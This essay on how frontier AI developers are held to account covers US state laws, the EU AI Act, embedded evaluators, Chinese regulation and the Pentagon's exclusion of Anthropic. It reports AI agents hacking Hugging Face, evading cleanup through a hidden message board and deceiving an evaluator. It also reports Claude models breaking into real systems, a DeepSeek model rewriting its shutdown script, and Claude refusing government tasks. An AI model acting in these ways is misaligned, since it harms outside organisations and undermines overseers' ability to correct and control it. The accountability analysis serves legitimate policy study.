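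| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold for the fullest duties | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
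| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | None | None | Yes, from the European market |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law therefore makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but the company chooses which ones. Anthropic says it handles such laws in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate SB 53. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it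 publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

An early dispute shows that whether a company has broken SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework did not require them for that model. The Midas Project could not sue, because only the Attorney General can bring a case under the law. Even a successful case would have cost OpenAI at most $1 million per violation.

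The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, while federal officials were trying to override state AI laws. The final version still creates an office to oversee large developers within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks.

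Europe's regulator, the European Commission, has the most power. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask a company to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion for refusing. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in full. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

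The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot stop a company from training that model in California or using it there. Still, the Act gives Europeans a legal forum that can question a foreign company, which Grant and Keohane thought outsiders usually lack. That forum exists because the company wants to sell to Europeans, and people in smaller or poorer markets have much less to bargain with.

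Thresholds based on computing power can also miss dangerous models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy analyst Dean Ball observes that some existing thresholds failed to cover reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would regulate companies rather than models, which would cover whatever they build or use internally. The state laws partly do this by adding a revenue test, but they still apply only to companies that train a model above the computing threshold.

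### The Hugging Face incident as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in an incident that lasted from May to July 2026 and tested these arrangements. An independent review found that about 700 agents attacked the company directly over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

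Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI at one point wiped the message board and rebuilt the service the agents had been using, but that the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. OpenAI's engineers had the best access to the evidence, yet about two months passed between the first signs in May and the July audit that explained them. An outside body that relied on OpenAI's reports could hardly have understood the signs sooner.

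It is unclear whom OpenAI had to tell. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, so this description may well fit, but OpenAI could have disputed nearly every part of it.

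If the incident did fit, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it, and discovery could mean the first signs in May or the audit in July. A deadline that starts with discovery gives a company little reason to investigate quickly. The report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps such reports confidential and cannot order anyone to stop. New York's law was not yet in force. In Europe, the code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cyber attack involving their models, but the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The European Commission could not impose fines until August in any case.

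OpenAI's managers could have stopped the agents in May if they had understood what was happening. The Foundation's safety committee has clear authority to block a release, but these agents were running inside the company. Hugging Face could defend its own network and perhaps sue. OpenAI itself eventually interrupted its training, after the damage to Hugging Face.

Most of what outsiders know came from disclosures that OpenAI chose to make. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company published its own findings on 26 August, alongside reports by two independent research firms. One team consisted of two members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent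 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could describe the attack in some detail, but such a short review, mostly of one week in July, would not explain why OpenAI missed the signs in May.

METR now wants AI companies to log every incident of this kind and have outsiders investigate the most serious, The Decoder reported. Aviation has worked this way for decades. American crash investigators publish their findings and do not need the airline's permission to examine the wreckage, whereas AI companies can still decide whether to let outside investigators in.

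The incident did lead at least one competitor, Anthropic, to check its own records. It searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed them, but the break-ins had already happened and came to light because the company decided to look.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

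Anthropic has let outsiders examine its claims about risk more closely than the law requires. METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion, but only because better evidence had appeared since the report. It found that Anthropic's original evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, so the review seems to have had some effect.

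The terms of these reviews have varied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. However, they had seen only the company's internal report, not the data behind it.

For its next, much deeper assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI in research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

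METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

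Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a dangerous threshold. A reader of the public report would have thought the company was further from that threshold than its own staff did.

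This was not a lie, and Anthropic did share the private version with people who could contradict it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing in August much alarming information that it did not have to disclose. But only METR could notice the difference in wording.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a version of the replacement argument applied to information. If publishing the evidence would help a less careful rival, keeping it secret may be safer. But it also means that the public can examine less of Anthropic's research as that research becomes more dangerous.

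METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. This helps, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had warned against relying on such trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgement, because nobody has yet settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Accountants, by contrast, can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because they agree on how to add them up.

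The assessment may still have had consequences. In the same week, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's published report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed that threshold. Four days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny mattered, though securities law may have mattered more, since a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such a filing.

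Congress could demand the evidence that Anthropic has redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. A committee could then study the evidence in private and question Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under oath, which no evaluator can do. Members of Congress also answer to voters. Committees already have this power and would only have to choose to use it.

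### Evaluators who can warn but not stop

Amodei promised in a September essay that Anthropic would go beyond occasional reviews and have embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

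In October six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto publication of their conclusions, an advance on the earlier reviews. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

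Money is a harder problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a test of independence under which evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. METR is unpaid, but Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

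OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

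Rosenbacke and colleagues think that even full access would not be enough, because embedded evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Their paper, *Who Can Say No?*, proposes that every developer answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders check that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
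3. What will the organisation do once AI systems are building their successors too quickly for people to check them?

An acceptable answer would include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a tested or previously used power to stop. A developer that has never stopped anything should admit it. For the third question, they want each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap between the two would show that checking was falling behind, though neither number proves that a model is safe.

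Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision depends on three things his plan lacks. The bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows these steps in advance. The supervisor can also act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an AI supervisor similar powers over a short list of decisions: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents work outside a closed environment. All the companies would pay into a common fund for the supervision.

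Bank supervisors also fail. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI supervisor would face the same temptation to wait, with less agreement about what counts as a warning sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that three of them have an interest in the proposal because they work on tools for reviewing decisions of the kind they recommend.

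Giving a supervisor the power to stop one company raises the replacement argument again, because an unsupervised developer could take that company's place. The proposal therefore starts with publication, which is a small burden for a company, and brings the power to stop into force only when enough developers have signed up. Its proponents think a lasting system needs a law, because a company could still withdraw from a contract when the supervisor objected to something valuable. A law would also settle whom the supervisor answers to, which a contract would leave to the companies.

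Ball proposes instead that governments authorise several private oversight bodies and let developers choose whether to join one. Developers that met their body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by their customers' misuse. This could attract companies that would resist a government inspector, and the bodies could try different methods. But people harmed by a certified company's model would lose one of the few ways they now have to hold the company to account, and developers might look for the most lenient body. Ball's plan includes government oversight to prevent that.

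### Asking a court to stop development

Some critics have gone to court instead of waiting for regulators to act. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

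A court can order a company to stop, which almost nobody else discussed here can do. An order against all five companies would also largely avoid the objection that if one American company stops, another will take its place, because all five would have to stop. But Chinese developers and American companies outside the suit could continue.

The plaintiffs have a difficult case. Private parties can use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it ruled that spending resources to counter a threat to their mission can be enough. Judges have also declined to use the law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, and whether a country should build frontier AI is a very large policy question. Many people who fear the technology would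 still rather have legislators decide that question.

Still, the suit could be useful even if the court doesn't order the companies to stop. Under one test that California courts use for unfairness, the judge weighs a practice's harm against its benefits. If the companies argued that halting would leave the technology to less careful developers, they would have to support that argument with evidence, and the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. This will happen only if the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed.

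## How are developers in China and other states without free elections held to account?

A Chinese AI developer answers mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which is both a government agency and an office of the Communist Party. The CAC can question a company about its chatbot, refuse to register the chatbot, or order it offline. It uses these powers mostly to control what AI products tell the public. China has far fewer rules on models that could help with a biological attack or escape human control.

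### Registration before release

Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the Chinese public. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot. The Interim Measures that introduced this requirement also require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They exempt models that a company uses only for internal work or research, and contain no specific rule on publishing a model's weights.

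The company first tests its model against a technical standard from 2024. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. Others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The second limit prevents a developer from passing by making the model avoid politics altogether. Officials then run their own tests. By March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services.

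The security company Recorded Future (2025) concluded that these rules delay products for the public but are unlikely to hold back advances at the frontier.

Other rules apply once a service is running. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, both visibly and in the file's hidden data, and that enforcement intensified in 2026. Rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026 ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. A draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, but the CAC and its partner agencies dropped that requirement, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by the Beijing research organisation Concordia AI. Companies must instead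 take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

In April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other bodies required companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The rule could restrain dangerous research, but AI Safety in China notes that its effect will depend on details that officials have yet to write.

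China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It gives regulators a basis for future AI rules but does not create detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The national legislature included an AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft. Law professors at Nanjing University have proposed a draft that would ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance". Under that wording, the state that carries out the surveillance would also decide which surveillance is lawful.

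People harmed by AI can also sue. Under a recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a software-based generative AI service is liable only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care when their systems are more autonomous.

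### Stronger warnings, few duties

Chinese leaders now discuss the gravest risks openly. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave his first known warning about losing control of AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In September the standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape a closed test environment. But the framework sets no binding thresholds for the most capable models, and developers still have no duty to test them for dangerous capabilities, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Antipov (2026), *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*.

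Observers disagree about how much officials' priorities have changed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what its contributors heard around the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" still meant security and information control. AI companies treated it as a matter of compliance. Paul Triolo saw a larger change, with a growing network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies working on frontier risks. Both may be right, because these bodies can study a danger long before anyone has the power to act on it.

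The Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps the most capable Chinese evaluator. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a product. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors. Chinese officials are preparing safety standards that would cover development as well as use, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), but reports of the plan include no timetable.

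### What safety tests have found

The chatbot tests that Chinese companies run for regulators seldom become public. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises SemiAnalysis's finding that, of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. Only nine of those results were available by launch. Antipov adds that only three documents covered cyber or biological capabilities.

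The count covers five years of releases, including many made before anyone worried much about such capabilities. A company may also have tested a model without publishing the result. The 3.6 per cent figure therefore measures what companies disclosed, not how careful they were. Without the same count for American companies, it also cannot show how far apart the two countries are. Anthropic's count of safety results from thirteen leading Chinese developers has the same limits. Anthropic also wrote that none of the thirteen had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

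Tests of the models themselves are better evidence. In the US government test, a DeepSeek model from May 2025 complied with nearly all malicious requests once testers used a common trick. Anthropic cites an April 2026 assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to weapons of mass destruction far less often than American frontier models did.

Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would resist being switched off. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 40 per cent figure matters more for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it runs it without those filters.

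American companies do not score well either. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an index in which independent experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Meta and xAI did about as badly as the Chinese companies, with grades around D, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The index relied heavily on what companies disclose, which favours those that publish a lot. Even so, the results give little support for ranking developers by country alone.

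### DeepSeek's voluntary policy

Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but detailed company policies took longer to appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such policies, none of them Chinese. DeepSeek published a summary of its own policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

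DeepSeek will approve online services and open weights separately, and will test a model without the online filters before publishing its weights. It sorts each model into one of three tiers for each kind of risk (Liu 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*).

| Tier | How capable the model is | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
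| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

The tiers depend on marginal risk, so DeepSeek can put more of its models in the lowest tier whenever a rival publishes a more dangerous one. Like OpenAI's exception for careless rivals, this rule would let standards fall if every company adopted it.

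DeepSeek's ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product. It invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them. The committee can delay a release, but its members work for DeepSeek, so its oversight is closer to Anthropic's internal approval process than to accountability to an outside forum.

Z.ai has shown some restraint without a published policy of this kind. In August its GLM-5.3 nearly matched American models at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The delay was responsible, like Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, but Z.ai could have decided otherwise.

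### Can a government that voters cannot remove control AI better?

Anthropic and others who want democracies to lead in AI argue that nothing would stop the Chinese government from using powerful AI for repression and military advantage. Anthropic cites the surveillance system in Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also says that the Chinese army buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The opposing argument is that a government with so much power over companies could stop a dangerous project faster than a democracy could.

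The Chinese government has that power. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws. That is more than a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. Beijing could also order every Chinese developer to slow down at the same time, so that no domestic rival could take a cautious company's place.

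To use this power well, the government needs to hear about dangers early. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new pneumonia, which turned out to be Covid-19. Party investigators later found the reprimand improper, but by then he had died and the disease had spread around the world. An engineer at a Chinese AI company might reasonably fear the same treatment for reporting a dangerous model. Companies in democracies miss warnings too, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face, but a free press and independent courts make it harder to suppress a warning permanently.

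The government also has reasons to want speed. A state plan calls for new intelligent devices and AI agents to be in use across more than 70 per cent of their market by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Graylin writes that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A leader who slowed a local AI company could do worse on the first three, while a safety problem might not appear until after the leader had moved on.

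A more direct test came in November 2026, when Moonshot decided to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the model's skill at cyber attacks. Chinese officials may have reviewed the risk and accepted it, or they may not have examined it. Nobody outside the government could require them to say which. The case shows that a government with the power to stop a release may not use it, though it does not prove that Beijing would ignore a greater danger.

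Bovens's definition applies differently to a Chinese company and to the Chinese state. The company's forum is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can demand an explanation, judge it and punish the company. On content, the company is more accountable to a regulator than any American developer is. The CAC has the same powers over catastrophic risks but has asked for much less.

The Chinese state has no comparable forum. Officials answer to their superiors, and Party investigators can ruin their careers, but the leaders at the top answer to nobody outside the Party. The national legislature can legally question ministers, but the Party controls its membership, the courts and the press. Making companies more obedient to the state would therefore do nothing to prevent repression, and could make it easier. China's National Intelligence Law already requires organisations to assist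 intelligence work, which leaves a developer little room to refuse.

The American government can also act quickly against a company. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House in effect created a system of advance approval for frontier models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In the United States, unlike in China, companies and voters can challenge such a decision afterwards. This is a strong reason to prefer the United States when the danger is a government misusing AI, but a weaker one when the danger is an accident, because neither country has yet made independent safety tests a general legal requirement for building the most capable models.

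Some Chinese developers rank the two countries the other way round. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. He also made the replacement argument, writing that if he slowed his own work, other companies' models would still develop. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, in which Liu broke off a remark about communism because he feared the censors would not allow it. His suspicion of powerful American companies may be reasonable, but he could not discuss his own government as freely.

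### Gulf money and data centres

The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are monarchies where no election can remove the ruler. They invest heavily in AI, including in American developers, and some host computing for those developers. This makes it hard to divide the AI race into a democratic side and an authoritarian one.

Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024. In July 2025, however, Amodei told his staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, according to a message that Wired obtained. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. He relied on a version of the replacement argument, saying that other companies were already accepting Gulf money and that Anthropic would be at a disadvantage if it alone refused. He still opposed building large training centres in the region, because they could give authoritarian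 governments control over part of the AI supply chain.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, helped lead a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Neither can choose most of Anthropic's directors, but each can refuse to contribute to the next round, which gives it some influence over a company that needs enormous sums for computing. Amodei anticipated this and wrote that Anthropic should hold firm if investors asked for more than a financial return. The funds' influence is a form of what Grant and Keohane call fiscal accountability, which most Americans at risk from Anthropic's models cannot exercise.

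In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building as part of a planned campus five times as large. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX, so he has a role in hosting one American developer and financing another. G42 was on METR's list of companies with a frontier safety policy when no Chinese developer was, although Emirati voters have no more power to remove their ruler than Chinese citizens have.

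The American government keeps some control because it decides which advanced chips G42 may import. It used this control in 2024, when G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment in connection with a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. But the Emirati government controls the land and the electricity, and American investigators would need its cooperation to enter the building. If OpenAI's agents attacked another company from Abu Dhabi, Congress could question OpenAI's managers in Washington, but it could not compel Sheikh Tahnoon to testify.

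## Who should set the limits on military AI: companies, the executive or the legislature?

The US Congress has the best claim to set the limits on military AI, but by 8 December 2026 it had not passed the rules that senators drafted in June. Until it does, the Pentagon decides how to use AI within existing law, and companies decide what to sell it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It lost its military business, and a competitor announced a deal with the Pentagon the following day.

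### The contract and the two bans

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic already supplied Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a company that builds data systems for governments. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans".

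In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would prevent suppliers from forbidding any use the law allows. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to treat Anthropic as a security risk, and also to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since the second treated Claude as essential to national security.

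Anthropic refused on 26 February. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

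The Pentagon also had practical complaints. According to the court's opinion, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation already under way overseas.

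### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and a company has to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on buying for the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on buying by all federal agencies |
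| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Ruling | August 2026: unlawful retaliation | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She concluded that the government had violated the Constitution's protection of free speech by punishing the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban on Anthropic across the federal government and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company.

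The Washington judges found a different motive in much the same events. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential, not because the company campaigned for regulation. The majority accepted Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic had told the courts that it could not switch Claude off or alter it remotely once it was running on the military's own classified systems. That answers the worry about deliberate sabotage, but a model can still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it.

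The 2018 law helped the Pentagon because it defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that any person, not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and a San Francisco company that openly states its terms is hard to describe as one. Anthropic argues that the 2018 law was also meant for hostile acts.

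The judges also disagreed, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting from the decision to uphold the exclusion. Republican presidents appointed all three judges on the panel, so party loyalty does not explain the split.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped a step Congress required. The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but an agency can act first if national security is urgently at stake. Hegseth used this exception, and Anthropic received notice by email the day after he decided. The majority nevertheless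 found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

The full court may well agree to hear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive. As of 20 November, he expected it to take up this case too.

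Currently, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems, including the work contractors do on them, but it cannot make those contractors end all other business with Anthropic. The company told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

Other technology companies have reason to worry about the Washington ruling, even those that gained from Anthropic's exclusion. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Amazon, called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their status. A company that negotiates hard over a contract now has to consider that the customer might exclude it as a threat instead of just buying elsewhere.

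### The case for the executive

"In our Republic," Katsas wrote for the majority, "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks. Democracies have good reasons to keep armed force under elected leaders. A contractor that decides which lawful missions its product will support has a share in military command, but voters cannot elect or remove it.

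The principle matters more when a company has worse motives. Suppose a supplier with many customers in China forbade the Pentagon to use its model to defend Taiwan. Most people who admire Anthropic's two bans would object strongly, so they could not justify those bans by claiming that suppliers have a general right to set military policy. They would have to argue that Anthropic's limits were better, and elections and legislatures exist to settle that kind of question.

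Contractual limits are also awkward in practice. Military systems combine products from many companies, and an officer can't stop during an operation to compare their terms of service. Pentagon officials can also argue that the Chinese army, which American forces might have to fight, is unlikely to accept limits from its suppliers.

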